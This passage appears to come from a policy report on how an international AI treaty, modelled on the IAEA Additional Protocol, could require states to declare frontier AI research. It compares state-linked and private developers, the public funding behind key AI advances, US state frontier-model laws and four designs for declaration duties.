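The next table shows the share of each country group's own frontier activity that its government would declare. It mainly uses the 95 notable models of 2025 as weights, because estimates of individual developers' compute are not available for most other countries.

| Country group | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Whole-developer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 1% | About 20% | 86% |
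| China | 0–17% | About 17% | Up to 40%, or nearly all if informal influence counts |
| Europe | Too few models to say | Too few models to say | Too few models to say |
| Gulf states | At least 33% | 67–100% | 100% |

The American figures apply the same fractions as before to the number of models. The four companies with Pentagon awards produced 43 of the 50 American models, or 86%. That is close to their 84% share when weighted by computing, so the choice between these two weights makes little difference.

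By Stanford HAI's count, Tsinghua University took part in four of China's 30 notable models, and a research institute of the Chinese University of Hong Kong took part in one. If these five are all different models and all state-linked, they make up 17% of the total. The whole-developer rule could add three models from ByteDance and four from DeepSeek, because the state now holds small stakes in both companies. Alibaba produced 11 models, so the share would rise a great deal if China's government turned out to have a link to its research.

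The Chinese figures on the first two readings are probably too low because they leave out secret military contracts and projects that officials ordered informally. The American figures also leave out secret contracts.

The list contains only two European models, one French and one British, so reclassifying one would change Europe's result by 50 percentage points. Under either reading, the criterion would cover research groups that train models on Europe's public supercomputers, but not a private developer that rents its own machines. Europe's total therefore depends on how its few private developers compare in size with its public projects. In the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, the EU had 50,000 H100-equivalents, against 850,000 in the United States.

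The Gulf estimate gives equal weight to three developers, so reclassifying one changes the result by 33 percentage points. The Technology Innovation Institute qualifies under any reading of the criterion, Humain qualifies under the broad reading, and G42 qualifies only if Abu Dhabi controls it.

The formula can also combine the two largest countries. With weights of 50 and 30, the reach is about 1–7% on the narrow reading, 20% on the broad reading and 69–91% under the whole-developer rule. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Using those shares as weights still gives about 20% on the broad reading, because the estimates for the two countries are so close.

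### Who would bear the burden

The narrow reading places the heaviest burden on countries where the state does the research itself. Abu Dhabi would have to describe its institute's work on training methods, although the institute's models have never led the field. The United States would describe a few defence projects and some work at national laboratories, but almost nothing that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do.

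A Gulf government would probably object that the clause is based on ownership, when other states are worried about capability. It could add that its scientists would give information to richer competitors and get almost none in return. China could make the same argument about its public laboratories, though less convincingly, because its strongest developers are mostly private and would also fall outside the clause.

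The United States might answer that the difference in treatment between government laboratories and private companies is deliberate. A government can use its own laboratory for any purpose it chooses, so other states have more reason to ask about it. A private company has trade secrets and shareholders, and its government may have no right to the information. If a contract worth less than 1% of a company's budget exposed its main research to an international body, some companies would stop working for the government.

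The Gulf objection seems stronger. States would want such a treaty mainly because of what frontier AI can do, and a dangerous training method is just as dangerous if a private company discovers it. The American answer is a reasonable argument for limiting what a government must know, but it does not show that the resulting declarations would be balanced.

The broad reading would only partly even out the shares of frontier research that different states would declare. The Gulf states' share would be at least thirty times as large as the United States' on the narrow reading, and still three to five times as large on the broad one. The broad reading would also make the American declaration depend heavily on how much the Pentagon had influenced each model, which other governments could not easily check.

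A rule that applied to every developer above a certain size, regardless of ownership, would remove the difference. It would also shift most of the work of declaring research to the United States, where most of the largest developers are. The states that complained about the narrow reading would have good reason to insist on such a rule, and American negotiators to resist it. It would no longer be a version of the state-link criterion, because it would cover even private companies with no connection to the state.

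### What the declaration would miss

The criterion would not cover most of the frontier research that is likely to change what the best models can do.

Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code, according to Stanford HAI. Outsiders can test these models but cannot tell how the developers made them.

Methods can differ greatly in how much training compute they need to produce similarly capable models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about an eighth of its estimate for Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier. Yet GPT-5 scored 150 on the capabilities index and Grok 4 scored 147. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored almost as high as GPT-5 with about 2% of Grok 4's training compute. Epoch calls its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. Better data or more compute used when answering may also explain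 part of the difference.

Declarations would also omit large internal experiments. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If half were available for R&D at 40% utilisation, they could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day, nearly five times what Switzerland's Apertus project used in total. OpenAI could therefore run an experiment in one day that used more compute than any public model described above, and its government would not have to declare it.

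Failed experiments can be useful to a competitor, who learns what not to try, but published papers and finished models rarely include them. Under the criterion, a publicly funded university project would have to report its aims every year whether it succeeded or not, while a private developer could spend a hundred times as much on the same question without having to report it.

Automated research would be the hardest kind to track, even if a government had to declare it. The IAEA's sample entries are written for a project with a title, a team and an expected end date. When an AI system tries hundreds of small changes to a training method, the work may have none of these, and the company may not know which change matters until afterwards. Yearly updates would also be too infrequent. Claude's role in Anthropic's research grew so fast in 2026 that an entry submitted in May could have been badly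 out of date by August.

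## Where the ideas behind frontier models come from

The estimates so far cover computing, models and money, and by these measures the state's part in frontier AI usually looks small. A defender of the state-link criterion could reply that these measures leave out the state's main contribution, which is ideas. Governments pay university researchers to find better methods, and companies then use those methods in models that no university could afford to train. If most of the important ideas began this way, other states would learn a good deal about the frontier from a declaration of state-linked research, even if it left the companies out.

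### Twelve advances and who paid for them

The table covers ten well-known advances and two from 2025. This hand-picked sample is only illustrative and is meant to include model design, training and efficiency. It favours open research because it could not include methods that companies kept secret. The third column lists the public bodies acknowledged as funders in each paper.

| Advance | Main affiliations | Public funder | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
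|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion models, 2015: generate images by learning to remove noise | Stanford, Berkeley | US Office of Naval Research | Yes | Yes |
| Mixture-of-experts layers, 2017: use only part of a model for each piece of text | Google, Jagiellonian University | None | No | Possibly |
| Transformer, 2017: the design behind most large language models | Google, Toronto | None | No | Possibly |
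| Reinforcement learning from human feedback, 2017: trains a model on people's judgements | OpenAI, DeepMind | None | No | No |
| Scaling laws, 2020: predict performance from model size, data and compute | OpenAI, Johns Hopkins | None | No | Possibly |
| Chinchilla, 2022: balances a model's size against its training data | DeepMind | None | No | No |
| FlashAttention, 2022: makes a Transformer's central step faster | Stanford, Buffalo | Several US agencies | Yes | Yes |
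| Direct preference optimization (DPO), 2023: a simpler way to train on people's preferences | Stanford | US Office of Naval Research | Yes | Yes |
| PagedAttention, 2023: fits more users' requests into a chip's memory | Berkeley, Stanford, San Diego | MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi | No | Yes |
| GRPO, 2024: reinforcement learning that needs less memory | DeepSeek, Tsinghua, Peking University | None | No | Possibly |
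| DeepSeek-R1, 2025: teaches reasoning by rewarding correct answers | DeepSeek | None | No | No |
| Muon at large scale, 2025: roughly halves training compute | Moonshot, UCLA | None | No | Possibly |

Governments would have had to declare three of the twelve on the narrow reading, and four, perhaps as many as nine, on the broad reading. "Possibly" means that a company did most of the work but at least one author also had a university affiliation. The broad reading could cover such a project if, for instance, the state was paying that author's fellowship. Company papers often have no funding statement, so a missing acknowledgement doesn't prove there was no public money.

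PagedAttention acknowledges a dozen donors, nearly all of them companies. One is MBZUAI, a university that Abu Dhabi's government founded, so on the broad reading the United Arab Emirates would have to declare work done in California. The United States would have to declare it only if the general subsidy of a public university counts as funding.

A longer list, in Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), gives a similar result. It covers 36 methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. Barnett labelled 29 as industry work and seven, or 19%, as academic. The labels show who did the research but not who funded it. At least some of the academic work received public money. AdamW, a common method of adjusting a model during training, came from the University of Freiburg with support from the European Research Council.

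The list may overstate the companies' contribution because developers tend to cite their own work, or understate it because the list leaves out the methods of closed models such as OpenAI's. It also covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large amount of text.

The published experiments for six of the seven academic methods used less than 10²¹ FLOP, which is about 700 hours on a single H100. A compute threshold high enough to exclude trivial projects would probably have excluded these six methods too.

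### Ideas one step further back

The defender's argument is stronger if it includes the earlier research that companies built on. The Transformer relies on a technique called attention, which lets a model give more weight to the parts of a text that matter most for the next step. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced it for translation in 2014, and they thanked several Canadian public funders in their paper. Google's researchers then built the whole Transformer around it.

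Public money may also have helped fund methods credited to companies. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) traced the methods behind the ten largest language models with public documentation and compared the companies responsible. Google's methods were the most widely adopted, and OpenAI's were used about a third as often. One method credited to Google is LayerNorm, which keeps training stable. Researchers at the University of Toronto, one of whom was also at Google, developed it with funding from both Google and Canadian public bodies.

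Patent studies measure such indirect links across all fields. A 2019 study in *Science* counted a patent as relying on federal research if the government had funded the work behind it, or if the patent cited a government patent or a government-funded paper. By this measure, 28.2% of patents by US inventors relied on federal research in 2017, up from about 20% in 1997, according to ITIF (2020), a technology policy institute in Washington.

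The figure doesn't give the share for AI, and an indirect link of this kind would be too broad a basis for a declaration. The Transformer would count because its paper cites the 2014 work on attention, but Canada could not have reported Google's project just because it had funded that earlier work.

### Which ideas mattered most

A count of methods gives a small improvement the same weight as the Transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) instead estimates how much compute each method saves. The researchers changed one part of a small model at a time and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most changes saved less than half of the compute, and all of them together cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

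The researchers then trained models of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with compute. Extrapolating to 2023, they estimated that better methods had made training 3,360 times as efficient as with an LSTM. Switching to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and Chinchilla's rule for balancing model size and data accounts for another 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, where equal multiples count equally.

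Google researchers produced the first and DeepMind researchers the second, both without an acknowledged public funder. Even if governments had paid for every other method in the estimate, their direct share would be only 12%. The result is fragile because it is extrapolated over several orders of magnitude from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters.

The experiments also left out better training data, which may matter more than model design. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, 2026) trained small models using combinations of public data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better designs 3.7-fold. Patel and Han warn that the gains from data may be smaller in large models.

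The state's part is hard to estimate because nobody has traced the funding of all the data sets. Universities contribute, since the most expensive of Barnett's seven academic methods was a way of using high-quality data late in training. But OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and they publish little about how they prepare it. The same article puts the yearly improvement in training efficiency at about tenfold, with a plausible range of twofold to 50-fold. With a range that wide, a precise figure for the state's share of progress would be meaningless.

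There is better agreement that extra compute has contributed more than new methods:

- Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They attributed 60–95% of the gains to compute and 5–40% to better methods.
- Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. Progress that all developers shared was worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute, while the compute of the best models grew about 5,000-fold.

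On these figures, a measure based on compute doesn't understate the state's part by much. But the defender can fairly reply that some ideas make large amounts of compute usable in the first place. Patel and Han consider this the main contribution of better model designs, and FlashAttention is one of their examples. A statistical comparison may then attribute progress to compute alone when it also needed the idea. A method that every developer already uses, whoever paid for it, also explains none of the differences between their models.

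The older results are also becoming dated. Patel and Han note that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, which none of these estimates measures properly. Companies developed three of the four methods in the table for training on feedback or rewards, and only DPO has acknowledged public funding.

### Industry's share of AI research

AI researchers have been moving to companies for two decades. About 70% of people with a doctorate in AI take jobs in industry, up from 20% twenty years earlier, according to MIT's Sloan School of Management. Companies' hiring of AI researchers had risen eightfold since 2006, while the number of university research faculty had stayed roughly flat.

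The change has been slower in published papers. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), which reviews the literature, also describes significant growth in papers written by companies alone and by companies with universities.

The joint papers could widen a declaration, because an entry for a publicly funded project would also describe a partner company's part in it. This is one of the few ways the criterion would reveal research inside a private developer, though only research the company had chosen to share with a university.

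Papers are becoming a worse guide to companies' research. Gnewuch and Ruas found that the share of conference papers with funding from large technology companies fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. They caution that this may not mean less research, since the companies may no longer need conferences to attract attention. OpenAI left the model's size, training data and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. If companies publish less, the universities' share of papers can rise even if they produce a smaller share of new ideas.

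### Would the exclusion of basic research remove these papers?

Under the IAEA's test, research is exempt as basic unless it would have a direct application to a listed process.

The purpose can matter more than the science, since chemistry for recovering a medical isotope is exempt even if it resembles reportable work on reprocessing. If an AI treaty's list of processes contained only "training general-purpose models", the questions would sort some of the sample as follows:

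- **FlashAttention and DPO:** Both answers are yes. Each is a practical method that developers can use when they train a language model.
- **Diffusion models:** The 2015 paper proposed a new kind of statistical model and tested it on simple data and small images. Its authors weren't building a product, so a government could reasonably have called it basic research.
- **The Transformer:** It had a direct application, but the paper was mainly about translation. In 2017 an official could have answered no to the second question, as with the medical isotope.
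- **Scaling laws:** OpenAI could use the results to plan larger models, which makes the study reportable. A physicist who measured the same relationship out of curiosity could call it basic.
- **PagedAttention:** It makes models cheaper to run. The second answer is yes only if the list also includes running them, or if developers use the method during training.

The exclusion would therefore remove one of the three advances that the narrow reading covers. It would remove more if officials judged research by its purpose at the time, because nobody can know in advance which translation method will prove useful for other tasks. A drafter could extend the second question to methods that are "readily usable" for training general-purpose models, but this would also cover a lot of ordinary machine learning.

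The IAEA asks states to declare research on the safe operation of a listed process, such as cooling a reactor after an accident, because safety is part of designing the process. It exempts studies of health and environmental effects. By analogy, research on reinforcement learning from human feedback would be reportable even if it was meant to make AI safer, because it changes how developers train models. A study of how chatbots affect schoolchildren would be exempt.

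### What a declaration would add to a published paper

Anyone can read the publicly funded papers in the sample. A paper normally lists the researchers' institutions and funders and describes the method, which covers most of what a declaration entry would contain. It also gives the results, which the entry would leave out, so an inspector would usually learn more from the paper.

Under the IAEA's timetable, a declaration often wouldn't give the earlier notice that its supporters could claim for it, because the update due by 15 May covers the previous calendar year. FlashAttention, for example, appeared on 27 May 2022. An entry would have been due 12 days before the paper if the project began in 2021, but almost a year after it if the project began in January 2022.

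More frequent updates would help somewhat. States already report certain nuclear exports every quarter, within 60 days of the quarter's end. On that schedule, an entry for a project that began in January 2022 would have been due on 30 May, three days after the paper appeared.

An early entry might also be too vague to be useful. The grants behind FlashAttention included one called "Unifying Weak Supervision" and another for a centre that studies human movement. A government that declared these grants at programme level would have revealed little about a faster way to train Transformers. Even the researchers may not recognise an important idea at first, because methods whose benefits grow with scale can look modest in small experiments, as Gundlach and colleagues point out.

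Locations are a better argument, since a paper may name a university but not the computers its researchers used. Barnett's table has no hardware figure for 13 of the 36 methods, often because the original papers do not give enough information. But 12 of those 13 methods came from industry, so most of the gaps are in research the criterion would not cover.

The case for declaration is strongest for unpublished public-sector research, such as classified work and projects that a national laboratory does for a private customer. Declaring open research as well could help reveal such work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb. If a publicly funded AI group stopped publishing but its project stayed in the declaration, the international body could ask why.

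A company that stopped publishing would have no entry to compare. Mertens and colleagues estimate that some developers of smaller models need 61 times more compute than others to reach the same performance. Unpublished methods may explain part of this gap, but so may better data or training on a larger model's answers.

Governments could at least spend less effort on declarations that add little. They could attach a list of papers and grant numbers, just as they could attach a list of awards of public computing time, and write full entries only for projects that have published nothing in the past year.

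## Bringing private AI developers under a duty to declare

If states must declare only the AI research they fund, authorize or control, their declarations won't replace the information lost when a private developer stops publishing. A treaty could add a duty that covers private work. Its drafters would have to choose whether to require governments only to try to declare this work, give size more weight than ownership, require permission for large training runs, or cover all AI research on a state's territory.

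### Four designs

The mildest design copies Article 2.b.(i), the best-efforts duty for private nuclear research:

> State X shall make every reasonable effort to give the international body a general description and the location of AI research and development carried out anywhere in State X without a state link and specifically related to (a) cutting the computation needed to train general-purpose models or (b) AI systems that do AI research.

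The two topics replace enrichment and reprocessing. The IAEA illustrates the nuclear article with Central Laser Research, Inc., a fictional company that develops lasers for enriching uranium. The company's entry is as short as the entries for state-linked research.

The company might refuse to answer, and Mexico's complaint that the phrase "every reasonable effort" is imprecise would also apply. A drafter could define the phrase to mean that the government writes once a year to every developer it knows of and gives the international body the names of those that don't reply. The body could then at least ask about them. Under Article 2.b.(ii) of the protocol, if the IAEA asks about a private building near a nuclear site, the government must make every reasonable effort to find out what happens there. An AI body could ask about a data centre in the same way.

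A threshold duty is firm, and ignores ownership:

> State X shall give the international body a general description and the location of (a) every training run in State X that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP and (b) all frontier-relevant research in State X by any organisation that spends more than $100 million a year on such research, whoever owns the organisation or pays for the work.

The clause needs both parts, because researchers can test a new method with very little compute. The level of the compute threshold also matters. On Epoch AI's estimates, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5, while 10²⁵ would have covered both. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, at about 10²⁵, would have been borderline. Spending is a better test of size than revenue, since a new developer may spend heavily before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, a US company founded in 2024, raised about $3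 billion in its first year despite having no product.

A training licence would bring private work under the existing criterion:

> State X shall prohibit any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP in its territory unless a state body has approved that run by name.

The state must declare any run licensed under this clause, even though the clause doesn't mention declarations, because an official who approves a named run and could have refused it has "specifically authorized" it. If the treaty obliges every party to license runs, no party can shorten its declaration by regulating less. But the licence covers only the run in the application, so the experiments that led to it need no permission and remain undeclared.

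The widest design is a territorial duty:

> State X shall give the international body a general description and the location of all frontier-relevant AI research and development in its territory, or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control.

The Biological Weapons Convention uses similar words, obliging each party to stop anyone within its territory, jurisdiction or control from making biological weapons. A duty to declare with this scope is the only design that would certainly cover a three-person start-up with a good idea, although the government would still have to find the start-up. A treaty would still need the state link to cover research that a government funds abroad.

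Suppose a private developer in Ruritania spends $400 million a year on research. It runs 500 experiments of 10²¹ FLOP each, then trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The designs give these results:

| Rule | The 500 experiments | The final training run |
|---|---|---|
| State-link criterion alone | Not declared | Not declared |
| Best-efforts duty | Those on the two listed topics, if the company cooperates | Only if it is part of research on a listed topic |
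| Threshold duty | Declared, because of the company's spending | Declared |
| Training licence | Not declared | Declared |
| Territorial duty | Declared | Declared |

The experiments together use 0.25% as much compute as the final run but may contain most of the new ideas, so a licence alone would miss much of the research. The threshold duty seems the best compromise, because it covers large developers' experiments without making officials search for every small developer.

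### Can a government get the information?

Governments kept private research out of the firm duty in 1996, arguing that they had no authority to demand information about it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993, had already given reason to doubt this. It obliges states to declare private chemical plants whose output exceeds certain thresholds, such as 30 tonnes a year for some chemicals with both civilian and military uses. Germany, which pressed the argument hardest, had ratified the convention in 1994. According to the *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, IAEA staff pointed to the convention in October 1996 as a model for handling access to private property.

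A chemical plant is easier to find than a research project, so the comparison doesn't prove Germany wrong about research. But legislators have since created much of the missing authority over large AI developers.

Three US states have laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final changes to the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first law to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

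The table compares these laws with the EU AI Act and with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The New York details come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois details come from an engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, so the final act may differ in places.

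| Law | Trigger | What the developer reports | To whom | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model for the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice of the model, serious incidents, and technical documents on request | The European Commission's AI Office | Models solely for scientific research, and purely military or national security uses |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | A risk framework, a report on each new model, incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | None for universities; gives way to a conflicting federal contract |
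| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same, plus a statement of owners and addresses | The public and an office for financial services | Universities' academic research, the state's Empire AI consortium, government bodies |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The same as New York, plus a yearly audit | The public, the state emergency agency and the attorney general | Government bodies, but no general exemption for universities |
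| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences; very large computing clusters | Training plans, security, ownership of the model, safety tests; location and power of clusters | The Department of Commerce | None stated, but the duty for models named only "companies" |

The three state laws count the compute used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training run. Their definitions are nearly identical, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, because the largest developers operate in all three states.

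Germany's premise therefore no longer holds for large developers. Several governments already require private companies to provide information about models they built with their own money. The premise remains plausible for a small company that trains no large models, because these laws give officials no power to ask what it is working on.

The revoked US order was the closest of the five to a declaration. Developers had to report training that they were conducting or planning, and owners of very large clusters had to report where the clusters were. In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed to collect this information through a quarterly survey covering the next six months, but it had not adopted the rule when Trump revoked the order. The government had based the duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law for securing industrial supplies, so it could impose the duty on private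 developers and later drop it without going to Congress.

### What the laws cover and what they leave out

The state laws cover nearly the opposite set of organisations from the state-link criterion. They apply to the largest private developers, whose work the criterion mostly misses, and leave out most of the national laboratories and university groups that it covers. New York exempts academic research at accredited universities and California does not, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out. This difference matters little in practice, because no university is likely to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP.

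A national laboratory might use more than 10²⁶ FLOP. On the earlier estimates, a machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips could do so in about twelve days, and Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois wants such a machine. The Illinois bill covers only "nongovernmental" organisations, but a private contractor runs Argonne for the government, so it is unclear whether the law would apply to the contractor.

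The laws and the criterion overlap much less in the information they require than in the organisations they cover. A declaration describes research, whereas a state-law report on a new model gives its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers add a summary of the risks they assessed. The developer doesn't have to say how it trained the model or what else it tried. If Anthropic found a way to halve its training compute, the reporting lists in SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not specifically require it to tell anyone, unless the discovery affected a risk assessment or caused an incident.

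The EU's AI Act comes closer, because it requires developers to describe the training process and the compute in their technical documents. But the AI Office sees these documents only if it asks for them. The Act also exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, so a method that a company uses only in its own laboratory may never appear in the documents.

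The ownership statement and its timing are the New York and Illinois features most useful for a declaration. A large developer may not develop a frontier model in either state without a current statement on file. The statement must name every owner of at least 5% if the developer or its parent company is private, and every owner of at least 50% if the company is publicly traded. A government could use these statements to check whether a foreign state controls a developer, but a 15% owner would no longer have to be named after the company went public.

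A developer that files one of these statements has not obtained specific authorization for its research, under the definition suggested earlier, because neither bill gives officials an express power to refuse a complete statement. The statement also identifies only the company, not the training run.

Military work could be left out of both systems. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, and all three laws exclude lawful federal activity from the risks that developers must assess. If an AI treaty contained a national security exclusion, a secret Pentagon project at a private developer might not appear in either a state's files or the US declaration.

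The reports also go to state governments in California, New York and Illinois, but the U.S. federal government would make the declaration under a treaty. California's officials may send incident reports to the federal government but don't have to. A federal reporting law, or a requirement that U.S. states share their reports, would get this information to the federal government more reliably than informal requests.

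### A rule that follows federal money

US oversight of risky biological research shows how a duty works when it depends on public funding. The rules concern experiments that could, for instance, make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. Private laboratories can do such experiments, but the government has mostly relied on its power over grants to oversee them.

It has drawn the line in different places:

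- Under a 2014 policy, an institution that took federal money for life sciences had to review its work with any of 15 listed germs and toxins for certain kinds of risky experiment. This applied even if a private sponsor paid for the project. An institution without federal money had no such duty.
- A policy of May 2024 covered many more germs but tied its requirements to federally funded research. It encouraged others to follow the same practices voluntarily.
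- On 5 May 2025, a day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. His order also gave them 180 days to prepare a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous research without federal funding, and to propose legislation wherever they lacked authority.

The 2025 order gives some support to Germany's old argument, since it allows for the possibility of gaps in the government's power over private laboratories. Its remedy is the usual one of asking the legislature for more power. However, its main penalty is the loss of federal life-science grants for up to five years, which has little effect on a company that doesn't seek them.

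There is little public evidence that anyone moved a project to avoid these rules. In 2022 Boston University researchers reported that they had combined the spike protein of one strain of the COVID-19 virus with the rest of another. Their paper acknowledged a federal institute, which said the researchers had not told it about this work in advance. The university answered that it had paid for the experiments itself and that federal money had supported only tools and platforms. This looks like a dispute about tracing funds, and there is no sign that the university changed the funding to escape review.

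Another team, in Canada, rebuilt horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from mail-order DNA and published the work in 2018. The US drug company Tonix paid for it. US grant conditions did not apply, but Tonix had an ordinary commercial motive, because it wanted a vaccine. These cases show that private money can put work outside the rules, but not that people use it for that purpose. Successful evasion would leave few traces, since private laboratories have less to report.

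Stem cell research provides better evidence. In August 2001 President Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to lines that already existed. Douglas Melton's group at Harvard then created 17 new lines with private money, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion of state funding for stem cell research. Scientists who worked on new lines often bought separate equipment so that no federal money supported the work. But they were avoiding a limit on what they could study, which is a far stronger motive than avoiding a short declaration form.

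### Moving AI work out of public hands

Moving an AI project out of government funding can be cheap. In the earlier example of a $2.5 million university project, the company could pay the ministry's $200,000 share itself, which would raise its own costs by about 9%. It might do so just to keep a competitor from learning about the project.

Governments could also move work into the private sector themselves. For example, a ministry could transfer a national laboratory's training team to a company and later buy the finished model as an ordinary product. If officials asked for the model in advance, the company would be doing the research on the state's behalf, but if they only expected the company to offer it, the government could argue that the work was private.

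A clause could keep the duty alive for a while:

> Research remains under this duty for three years after its state link ends, if the same researchers or a successor organisation continue it.

A government could comply only if it could still obtain the information, so its grants and transfer agreements would have to require yearly reports for the same three years. Researchers would agree to this requirement when they accepted the funding. The requirement would not cover a company that had only read their published paper.

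Another remedy, suggested by the 2014 biology policy, would require an organisation that took public money for AI research to report all its work on a short list of topics, whoever paid for each project. A university could then not avoid the duty by charging one project to a private gift. Because it would cover only the listed topics, the rule would be much narrower than one that treated all of a company's research as state-linked because of a single contract. But an organisation could still escape the duty by giving up public money altogether.

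A developer could not escape a threshold duty by changing who funds a project, because the project's compute and the organisation's spending would stay the same. It could instead split its research among several companies, each spending less than $100 million. SB 53 offers a partial solution, since its revenue test includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates. An AI clause could likewise combine affiliates' spending and related training runs. This would not stop a developer from moving its researchers to a country outside the treaty, which is a weakness of all four designs.

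### How published proposals sort research

The best-known proposals for AI agreements mostly pay no attention to who owns the research.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how states could verify rules on large training runs. Special chips would save occasional snapshots of a model during training, and inspectors would check these against the developer's account of the run. The system classifies activity by how much compute it uses and works the same way for a ministry as for a company.

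*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, instead proposes that each government supervise its own companies and that an international organisation certify whether the country's regulation meets agreed standards. Other countries could restrict AI trade with countries that failed. The proposal excludes military AI, so its scope depends more on what the AI is for than on who owns it.

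The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also restrict some research based on its content, regardless of who does it, including work on more efficient training methods. States would have to place any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in a monitored facility.

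The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) examines how states could check compliance with different possible agreements. It focuses on chips, data centres and the workloads they run, so its approach too is closer to a compute test than an ownership test.

| Proposal | Main basis for sorting | Does it depend on a state link? |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Training compute | No |
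| Trager and colleagues | Civilian AI in each jurisdiction | No |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Compute for training, content for research | No |
| Oxford Martin report | Compute and how data centres use it | No |

The state-link criterion is therefore an outlier, probably because these proposals are meant to limit or check what developers do, while the criterion only determines what a government can fairly promise to report.

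MIRI's draft also shows why declaring compute can't replace describing research. An experiment of 10²¹ FLOP takes less than two days on 16 H100s, so a group could test a method without a monitored machine even if compute limits were far below today's frontier. The draft therefore needs its separate rules on research, and inspectors would have to rely on methods such as interviews to enforce them. Inspectors could use a declaration to find out whom to interview, but it would include a small private group only if the state had a best-efforts or territorial duty to declare.

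### Objections

Developers would object first to the loss of trade secrets, since even a one-line entry could reveal to competitors that a developer has assigned a large team to a particular method. The US state laws address a related problem by letting developers remove trade secrets from published documents, provided they explain the redaction as far as they can and keep the full version for five years. The Illinois bill gives auditors the full version but lets the developer require them to read it on its premises and forbid them to take notes.

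Companies would find an international body harder to trust than an auditor they had chosen, because the body's staff would come from many countries, including those of the companies' competitors. The threshold duty could reduce the risk of leaks by requiring companies to declare the topic and scale of their research but not the method. An entry such as "training efficiency, 10–50 researchers, San Francisco" would still give other states more information than they have today. Updating entries only once a year would also reduce the risk, but the delay would make the information less useful to honest governments.

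Constitutional objections are strongest against inspections. During the nuclear negotiations, Spain said that parts of the draft conflicted with constitutional rules on private property. The Brookhaven history notes that in most countries people can expect less privacy as regulation increases. Frontier AI developers are still lightly regulated compared with nuclear operators. For chemical weapons, the United States found a workable answer in a 1998 law that requires officials to get the owner's consent or a warrant before inspecting a private plant. Since a declaration only requires a company to provide information, it should be easier to defend than an inspection.

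Free speech is a more serious problem in the United States. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. A developer might argue that having to describe its models' risks similarly forces it to express an opinion. The address and aim of a research project are closer to plain facts, and the company would report them in confidence. A treaty clause that required only these details would probably be safer than one that required risk assessments, but a court could disagree.

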